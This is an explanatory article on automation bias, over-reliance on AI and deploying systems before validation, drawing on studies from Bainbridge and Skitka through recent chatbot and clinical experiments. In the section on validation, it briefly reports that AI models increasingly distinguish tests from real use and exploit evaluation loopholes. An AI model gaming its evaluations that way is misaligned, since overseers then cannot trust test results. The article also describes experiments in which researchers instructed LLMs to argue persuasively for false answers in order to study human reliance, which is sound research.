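# Over-reliance on AI and the deployment of systems before they are validated

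## What do over-reliance and premature deployment mean?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting output that is wrong, or giving AI a task it cannot do well enough. An office worker who copies a chatbot's wrong sales figure into a budget over-relies on it, and so does a manager who has the chatbot draw up the whole budget when it cannot keep the columns consistent. Premature deployment means releasing or adopting a system before anyone has shown that it performs well enough for its intended use. Both the developer, which builds and releases the system, and the adopter, the organisation that puts it to work, can deploy too early. A town council, for example, deploys a chatbot too early if it lets the chatbot answer residents' questions about housing benefit after seeing only the seller's demonstration.

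Both problems now affect many people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Many of these systems run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce answers, documents or code in reply to written requests. Some work as AI agents, carrying out a task through a series of actions such as running code or sending messages. The concepts for describing what goes wrong are older than these systems. Most come from industrial plants and aircraft, where people were working alongside automatic controllers decades earlier.

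### Process control and the cockpit

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants in which an automatic system runs the process and a human operator stands by for abnormal conditions. The designer of such a plant may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are usually watching the system and taking over when it fails.

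Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that after months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and will have to take over when something is already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. This loss of unaided ability is now called deskilling. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in suddenly has no time to do this.

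Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms help, but someone must still notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the operator has little basis for overruling the computer.

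In this paper, Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and from plants she knew, and ran no experiment. The operators she described often had minutes or seconds to act, whereas a person reading an LLM's draft can usually take longer. Her argument is still directly relevant to human oversight, in which a person can review, correct or stop what an AI system does. Giving someone that authority does not give them the practice, information or time to use it.

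One part of the problem is usually called complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. A night guard is complacent if he looks at the camera feed once a shift even though the motion sensor fails every week. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes the objection of Moray and Inagaki (2000) that the term blames the operator for failing to detect signals. The objection is strong whenever an investigator infers complacency from the accident alone, because a person can check a reliable instrument at sensible intervals and still miss its one failure. Complacency is clearer in the case of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which Lee and See (2004) describe in *Trust in Automation*. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran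 aground.

Aviation researchers focused on a related tendency called automation bias, which is following an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a driver may follow the satnav and stop reading road signs. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the driver follows the satnav into a closed road. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer leaves "form" where "from" belongs because the spell-checker did not underline it.

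Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) measured both errors in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers split 80 student volunteers into two equal groups, one with a computer aid and one with instruments only. They told everyone that the instruments were 100% reliable, and told the aided group that the aid was very good but could be wrong. Skitka describes the task in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a study that matches this one in design and figures. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 such events over eight trials. The aid displayed no prompt for six of them, and for another six it displayed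 an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

The aided students missed 41% of the events for which no prompt appeared, an average of 2.44 out of six. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy.) When the aid displayed a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it 65% of the time. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all of them. The students did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that it prompted them correctly for 81% of events, and the actual figure was about 94%.

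The participants were undergraduates with ten minutes of full practice, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would err. But pilots made the same kinds of mistake. In a simulated flight described by Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they later said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

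In the student experiment, participants with the aid did better overall, a result that gets less attention than the error rates. Skitka's report gives totals of 88.67 correct responses with the aid and 83.68 without it, across all 100 events. The published abstract says that participants without the aid did better on a monitoring task, and they clearly did on the events where the aid failed.

### Relying too little, and relying well

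In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field the terms "misuse", for over-reliance on automation, and "disuse", for neglecting automation that would have helped. Disuse is close to what researchers now call under-reliance, which means rejecting or underweighting AI output that would have improved the decision. A shopkeeper under-relies on a stock forecast if she ignores it and keeps running out of milk, even though it regularly beats her own guesses. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

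Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber real ones even with a good detector when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. It will produce about ten false alarms for each real one. Operators who learn from experience to ignore the alarm will ignore the real one as well. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) points to a more general pattern known as algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even where it outperforms human judgement.

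Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a translator might keep the good sentences in a machine draft and rewrite the faulty ones. This standard is hard to meet because the person must tell right output from wrong, which is sometimes as hard as doing the task unaided. It is easier to meet when checking an answer takes less work than producing it, as with a sum that one can verify by working backwards.

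Parasuraman and Riley also defined abuse, in which designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance. They said abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. The link between how organisations introduce a system and how people then rely on it has therefore been in the literature for almost thirty years.

### What counts as validation

Validation is evidence that a system performs well enough for its intended use, gathered under the conditions of that use. A hospital that wants software to read chest scans could run it on scans from its own machines and patients, have its radiologists work with the results as they would on an ordinary day, and compare their conclusions with confirmed diagnoses. A high score on a public set of scans would be useful, but it wouldn't show how well the software works on scans from that hospital's older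 scanner or of its unusually elderly patients.

Intended use matters more in validating current AI than it did for a cockpit alarm. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading systems as "jagged" because they do well on some expert-level problems but fail at apparently simpler tasks, such as counting objects in an image. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at a similar one. They also find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer can test in good faith and still get results that do not hold once customers have the system.

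Deployment can be premature even if it turns out well. The council's chatbot may answer every question about housing benefit correctly, but its launch was premature because nobody had grounds to expect this when residents began to depend on the answers.

### Why one bad outcome proves little

Similarly, a person can use a system sensibly and still accept some of its errors. If a satnav picks a good route 99 times in 100, a driver who follows it every time will occasionally end up in a dead end, but checking each route against a map would take more time than the dead ends do. In an experiment where the researchers know the right answers, it makes sense to count every accepted error as over-reliance, but one such error does not prove that the person relies on the system too much overall.

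Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction that the flight instruments visibly contradict may be showing the bias, but if nothing contradicts the instruction, the pilot makes the same error without the bias. They would also exclude cases in which an unreasonable workload made checking impossible. They divide the remaining cases into people who never look at the contrary evidence and people who see it but follow the system anyway. If an accident report records only the wrong action, readers cannot tell which of these happened.

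Judging whether someone relies too much on AI requires many cases and a comparison with what the person would have done alone. In a hypothetical example, a person working alone is right in 80% of 1,000 cases. When reviewing an AI system's answers, the same person accepts 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, and decides the remaining cases alone, again with 80% accuracy.

| Out of 1,000 cases | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
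|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers | 900 | 700 |
| Errors after rejecting a right answer | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong AI answers | 100 | 300 |
| Errors from accepting a wrong answer | 80 | 240 |
| Errors after rejecting a wrong answer | 4 | 12 |
| Total errors with the AI | 93 | 259 |
| Total errors for the person alone | 200 | 200 |

The reviewer's habit is the same in both columns, and only the system's reliability differs. With the more reliable system, the arrangement cuts errors by more than half, but with the less reliable one it produces more errors than the person would have made without AI.

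When the AI is right, the reviewer makes an error 1% of the time (a 5% chance of rejecting the answer, then a 20% chance of deciding wrongly). When the AI is wrong, the reviewer makes an error 84% of the time, by accepting 80% of the wrong answers and deciding wrongly on a fifth of the remaining 20%. If *r* is the share of AI answers that are right, the expected number of errors in 1,000 cases is 840 − 830*r*. This equals 200, the number the reviewer would make alone, when *r* is about 0.77. For this reviewer, a system that is right less than 77% of the time therefore causes more errors than it prevents.

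Better checking lowers the AI accuracy needed to match solo performance. With the AI that is right 70% of the time, the reviewer would match solo performance by accepting no more than about 55% of the wrong answers. With the better AI, 80 of the 93 errors are wrong answers that the reviewer accepted, and rejecting all of them would reduce the total to 29.

The example assumes that the person is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others, though difficult cases may well be difficult for both. It also treats all errors as equally serious and keeps the acceptance rates fixed, though a run of visible mistakes might make the reviewer warier. Still, the same pattern appears in Skitka's data. Her aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held as failures became more common,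 with the same mix of missing prompts and wrong instructions, the aid would no longer increase the total number of correct responses once it failed on roughly one event in five.

Over-reliance and premature deployment belong in one subject because the harm from habitually deferring to a system depends on how often the system is wrong. A reviewer who sees one answer at a time cannot easily work out that error rate, so somebody has to measure it, preferably in a test that includes the reviewers. In the example, an adopter that skips this step cannot tell whether its arrangement is preventing 107 errors in every 1,000 cases or adding 59.

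## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

In two sets of experiments from 2026, people accepted between 6% and 96% of wrong AI answers. The rate was lowest when people were sure of their own answer, knew that the AI had been wrong before, and saw only its recommendation. It was highest when they were unsure, the AI had previously given a run of correct advice, and its answer came with supporting arguments. The participants were students and members of the public, and the rates also depend on what the researchers counted.

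### How researchers plant errors

Most experiments of this kind work like Skitka's flight task. The researchers choose questions with known answers, decide when the AI will be wrong, and count how often people follow it. With a chatbot, they set its answers through hidden instructions.

Researchers usually choose at random which of the AI's answers will be wrong. Otherwise, most of the AI's mistakes may be on hard questions, which people would often get wrong on their own. If some participants see a right answer to a question and others see a wrong one, any systematic difference in their results comes from the AI's answer.

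The rate at which people accept wrong answers depends on which cases are counted. Suppose 100 people answer a quiz question and can consult a chatbot that will get it wrong. Fifty ask the chatbot, and 40 of them submit its answer. The acceptance rate is 80% among those who asked, but 40% among all 100 people. If 25 of those 40 would have made the same mistake alone, the chatbot caused 15 errors. To estimate how many errors the chatbot caused, researchers need to know how people do without it.

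### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) report three studies in the working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, with hypotheses they registered before collecting data. Including a small online replication, the studies cover 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, each a single person's answer to one puzzle. Each person got seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer ten cents, which would make the total $1.20, but the correct answer is five cents.

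In Study 1, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had a ChatGPT assistant, running GPT-4o, next to each puzzle. Those with the assistant could question or ignore it, and could submit any answer. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

People opened the assistant in just over half of the trials. When they consulted it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all trials where the assistant was wrong, including those where people didn't open it, they followed the wrong answer about 42% of the time.

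Shaw and Nave calculated accuracy over all trials, whether or not people consulted the assistant. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14.3 points. The paper's abstract gives the loss as 15 points.

The 80% figure overstates the harm the assistant did, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach alone. If the assistant made no difference when people left it closed, all the extra errors came from the 52.8% of trials in which they opened it. That is about 27 extra errors for every 100 times people consulted the assistant when it was wrong. Most of the other people who submitted its wrong answer would probably have been wrong anyway.

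The assistant also made people more confident in their answers, even though about half of its own answers were wrong. Average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 for people with the assistant and 65.3 for those without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In Study 3, participants rated each answer separately, and their confidence was about the same whether the assistant had been right or wrong. Someone who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would therefore miss many of the AI's mistakes.

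#### A time limit, and money with feedback

Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit on each puzzle. Each participant had the assistant on all but one randomly placed puzzle, and on that puzzle the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to increase reliance on the assistant, but the evidence for this is weak. When people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without. The limit had a larger harmful effect after people rejected the wrong answer, as fewer of them then found the right one.

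When the assistant was right, it offset much of the effect of having less time. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use the assistant, so comparing them with everyone else is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

In Study 3, 238 of 450 online participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback on whether they were right. The others got neither the rewards nor the feedback. When the assistant they consulted was wrong, participants with money and feedback rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.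 The study cannot show whether the money or the feedback caused this, because everyone who got one also got the other.

The participants with money and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted. Their accuracy was 45.5% over all trials with a wrong assistant and 64.2% on the one puzzle without the assistant. In the group without money or feedback, accuracy was 30.7% with a wrong assistant and 42.4% without the assistant. A wrong assistant therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the first group and about 12 in the second. The difference between those two drops is uncertain because each person did only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that money and feedback removed the harm.

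### Is "cognitive surrender" different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave observed what they call "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when someone uses a calculator while working out a budget. They also distinguish it from automation bias, which they say concerns specific errors of commission and omission, while surrender is a broader dependence in which the person stops deliberating. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person.

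This contrast relies on a narrow reading of automation bias. Skitka and colleagues used errors to measure the bias, but the bias itself is letting a system replace one's own search for evidence, which is very close to surrender. Jovchevski and colleagues' account of automation bias includes people who never look at contrary evidence, and they are mostly the people the term "surrender" describes.

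Shaw and Nave inferred from people's answers whether they had stopped thinking, rather than measuring it directly. When someone consulted the assistant and its answer was wrong, they counted following that answer as surrender, which happened in 73.2% of such trials across the three studies. They counted rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%), and in the remaining 7.1% people rejected it but were still wrong. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, arrived at ten cents and then saw the assistant give the same answer would count as having surrendered, despite having thought about it. Recording people's answers before they opened the assistant would help to separate these cases.

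Shaw and Nave also argue from Study 3 that if people follow an AI only because they believe it is accurate, showing them its mistakes should make them follow it less. The rejection rate doubled, but most people still followed the wrong answers they consulted. I don't think this settles the matter, since participants had only a few puzzles to learn from and the assistant was right on about half of them.

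*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false AI output, reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) use the term differently. For them, it means the end state of a growing dependence on AI, in which users have handed the supervision of their own thinking to the system. Shaw and Nave's experiment with seven puzzles cannot test for that. Their finding is better described as automation bias in reasoning tasks, where the AI supplies an argument as well as an answer and people may come to regard the conclusion as their own.

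### An adviser that is always wrong

Shaw and Nave's assistant was unpredictable, so people could learn little about it except that it made mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave advisers a consistent record and tested whether people noticed. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions by text with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

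The adviser was an LLM instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false statements if necessary. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. The researchers warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

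The first three experiments used undergraduates. In Experiment 1 (123 people), participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in Experiment 2 (128 people) they did not. The fifth question in both was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the adviser's answer to it was right about half the time. In Experiment 3 (420 people), participants were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so anyone who switched gave up a right answer.

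The table gives the percentage of people who switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question, after a conversation.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, with feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

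With feedback, 21% of people gave up a confident, correct answer for an adviser that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, 48% did, which was not statistically different from the 38% for the always-right adviser. The rates for unsure people overstate the adviser's influence, because someone who is nearly guessing may switch anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3.

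The design helps explain why feedback mattered so much. The participant had already answered the first four questions with high confidence, getting two right and two wrong. An adviser that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the other two, while an adviser that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the participant saw two agreements and two disagreements. Without being shown the correct answers, the participant could tell which adviser they had only from the quality of its arguments.

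People responded to the quality of the advice to some extent. In the conversations without feedback in Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if that answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But they had not become warier of the bad adviser by the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

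People sometimes followed an adviser even when they knew it was bad. In Experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question.

Feedback also made participants easier to mislead, even about something they had been almost certain of. When they could see that the adviser had been right four times, 67% accepted its first wrong answer, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback.

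#### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared an LLM with human advisers, who were other online participants. The people taking advice learned the correct answers as they went along, and the advisers had been right on either all or half of the first four questions. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. These rates include both true and false advice, and conversations in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start.

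The figures for false advice on the fifth question, where the adviser always disagreed, are more relevant to over-reliance. People accepted false advice from the LLM 63% of the time and from a human 33% of the time. Since 94% of those advised by the LLM correctly identified it as AI, the result shows that people will follow advice they know comes from a machine. The difference is probably partly due to how well each side argued. The LLM's messages were about four times as long and used mathematics much more often. The human advisers had no special knowledge and sometimes had to defend an answer they had rejected, so the result does not show that people would trust an LLM over a doctor or an engineer.

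### When people can look up the answer

Participants in these experiments were not supposed to consult outside sources, but *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) allowed them to. The study gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong in three cases. Participants could question the chatbot further or consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

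Some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answers themselves. This is an inefficient way to catch mistakes, because those who always check spend time confirming right answers and those who never check miss every error they can't spot unaided.

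Participants over-relied on the chatbot even though they were free to check its answers. They also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm conversational style. Those who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. People chose their own sources, so this does not prove that a second chatbot is a better check than web search. Participants earned £0.10 for each question they answered, which gave them little reason to spend several minutes on one.

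Yazan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people answered medical questions with an AI system and could consult other sources. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people who used the AI were still less accurate overall than those who didn't.

Few studies have recorded whether people check AI answers. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies and classify all of them as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. Without a record of checking, a low acceptance rate could mean that people checked the answer, distrusted the AI in general or already knew better. Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people behaved when they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with an LLM whose responses contained planted false information. According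 to Blanchard and colleagues, the participants who relied most on the LLM often copied whole paragraphs and failed to read the task properly. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it.

### What carries over to daily life

The researchers planted errors at far higher rates than people would normally meet on such questions. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, and Jones and colleagues' worst adviser was wrong every time, although the underlying model could answer the questions correctly when asked to. If people accept 80% of the wrong answers they consult, they will accept 40 wrong answers in 100 consultations with an assistant that is wrong half the time, but fewer than two with one that is wrong 2% of the time.

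That calculation assumes that people would accept the same share of wrong answers from a better system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether 577 US adults would rely less on an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If bids had fallen in proportion to the tool's success rate, the average after five failures would have been $0.15, so people did respond to errors, but weakly.

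A bid measures willingness to use a tool, and someone who pays for an AI's help may still check its work. But the bids and the 67% who accepted a previously faultless adviser's first mistake give little reason to think that people would catch a larger share of errors if errors were rarer, and they may well catch a smaller share.

The participants had some reason to trust ChatGPT, since it is good at short arithmetic puzzles and the researchers had made it unreliable without telling them. But in the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone can add the two prices and see that ten cents is wrong, so participants had the contrary evidence that Jovchevski and colleagues require for automation bias. The mistake was more forgivable when a participant had no idea which country had more plant species and no reason to doubt the chatbot.

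Jones and colleagues chose unusual questions that people tend to get wrong, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. Confidence is often a better guide in everyday matters. For example, someone who knows their own town well can learn a lot about a chatbot from its mistakes about local bus routes, without being given the correct answers. But people often ask AI about things they do not know, which is closer to the experiments with unsure participants, where acceptance was highest.

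Instructions to argue for a false answer probably raised acceptance too. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer instead of having a conversation. When the AI had always been wrong, 16% of them gave up their correct answer without feedback and 6% with feedback, compared with 48% and 21% after a conversation. An LLM that makes a mistake without such instructions may still defend it fluently, but may also back down when someone questions it. Even when instructed to persuade, the LLMs in these experiments gave up false positions in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend one.

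Low stakes could also raise the rates. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments earned nothing extra for being right, and combining money with feedback made a clear difference in Shaw and Nave's Study 3. Someone deciding on a medicine has more reason to check than someone earning course credit, but trials with doctors are needed to show whether professionals do check more.

When researchers study an AI's own errors instead of planting them, it is harder to tell what went wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some with the help of an LLM. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Accepting wrong answers from the models cannot explain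 most of that gap, because the models alone were rarely wrong. Much of the useful information was lost in the conversation between the person and the AI.

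## Do professionals rely on AI too much or too little?

Professionals rely on AI both too much and too little. Doctors adopt many of an AI system's wrong diagnoses, yet they often improve little or not at all when they work with a system that is more accurate than they are. These two findings come from different kinds of experiment, and the same way of weighing advice can lead to both.

### When the advice is wrong

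In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested whether planted errors would mislead doctors who had training in AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

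Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had seen. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the partly wrong advice.

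Those averages understate the effect of a planted error, because the misled doctors still had sound advice on half of their cases. If they did as well on those cases as the other doctors, they named the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. That is about 29 extra wrong diagnoses in every 100 such cases, though the doctors were still right more often than not. Some of them never saw the bad advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

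The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than sound advice, but not that the misled doctors would have done better alone. An earlier Pakistani trial gives some reason to doubt this. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors with AI training worked through similar written cases. Those with an LLM scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The misled doctors scored 73.3%, far above the group without an LLM. The comparison is loose, since the trials had different participants and the cases may have differed in difficulty.

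#### Worse than working alone

Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues measured how accurately clinicians made diagnoses with and without AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, their survey ran from April 2022 to January 2023 and included 572 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. On two cases without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy was 75.9% with predictions from a standard AI model, but fell to 61.7% when the model was systematically biased. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that a model could be biased by patients' demographics.

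The standard predictions therefore raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. At those rates, a model would do more harm than good if its predictions were biased in more than about one case in five. Some clinicians also saw an explanation of the model's reasoning, but with the biased model this raised accuracy only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

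The largest drops in accuracy come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

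These gaps of 60 and 37 points combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have been right half the time, each kind of suggestion moved accuracy by about 30 points. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

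#### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a study in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors could see the suggestions in about half of the consultations. The researchers hid them in the rest to check how often a doctor independently reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant.

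When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Most of the apparent deference in this experiment was therefore agreement that would have occurred anyway. The 17-point difference may well be real, but it was not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

The assistant also helped. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without. This comparison favours the assistant, because doctors without it could not look anything up. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

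### When the AI is better than the expert

The evidence for under-reliance comes from experiments in which experts could use a system that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to an LLM and left others with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors' median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Even in the earlier Pakistani trial, where using the LLM helped doctors a great deal, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

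Such a shortfall may come from rejecting good advice, but information can also get lost in the conversation with the LLM, as it did in Bean and colleagues' trial with members of the public. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) avoided this second problem by showing the AI's prediction on screen, so nobody had to ask for it.

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment included 227 professional radiologists and the cases of 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that estimates the probability of several findings from the X-ray alone. Radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they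 would recommend treatment or follow-up. Since many chest diseases have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

By that measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average distance between those predictions and their own shrank by 18.3%, but the radiologists' average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, reducing their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4%.

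Although the AI predictions produced no gain on average, they helped when they ruled out a finding with high confidence and did harm when they were uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that nothing was there. About 48% of the radiologists did better with AI.

#### Two mistakes in combining evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how each radiologist combined two pieces of evidence. One is the radiologist's own odds that a finding is present, so that a 75% probability means odds of 3 to 1. The other is the likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction, which is how many times more probable that prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would multiply the two. In logarithms, this means adding them with a weight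 of 1 on each. The model that fitted best had much lower weight on the AI:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 50% chance that a finding is present, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. Giving the prediction full weight should raise the radiologist's estimate to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, the estimate rises only to 64%. Agarwal and colleagues call this underweighting "automation neglect".

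AI made some judgements worse because radiologists treated its opinion as independent evidence, when it was based on the same X-ray as their own. Their other mistake, giving the AI's opinion too little weight, cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who adjusts their judgement too little still adjusts it in the right direction, and so should gain something on average.

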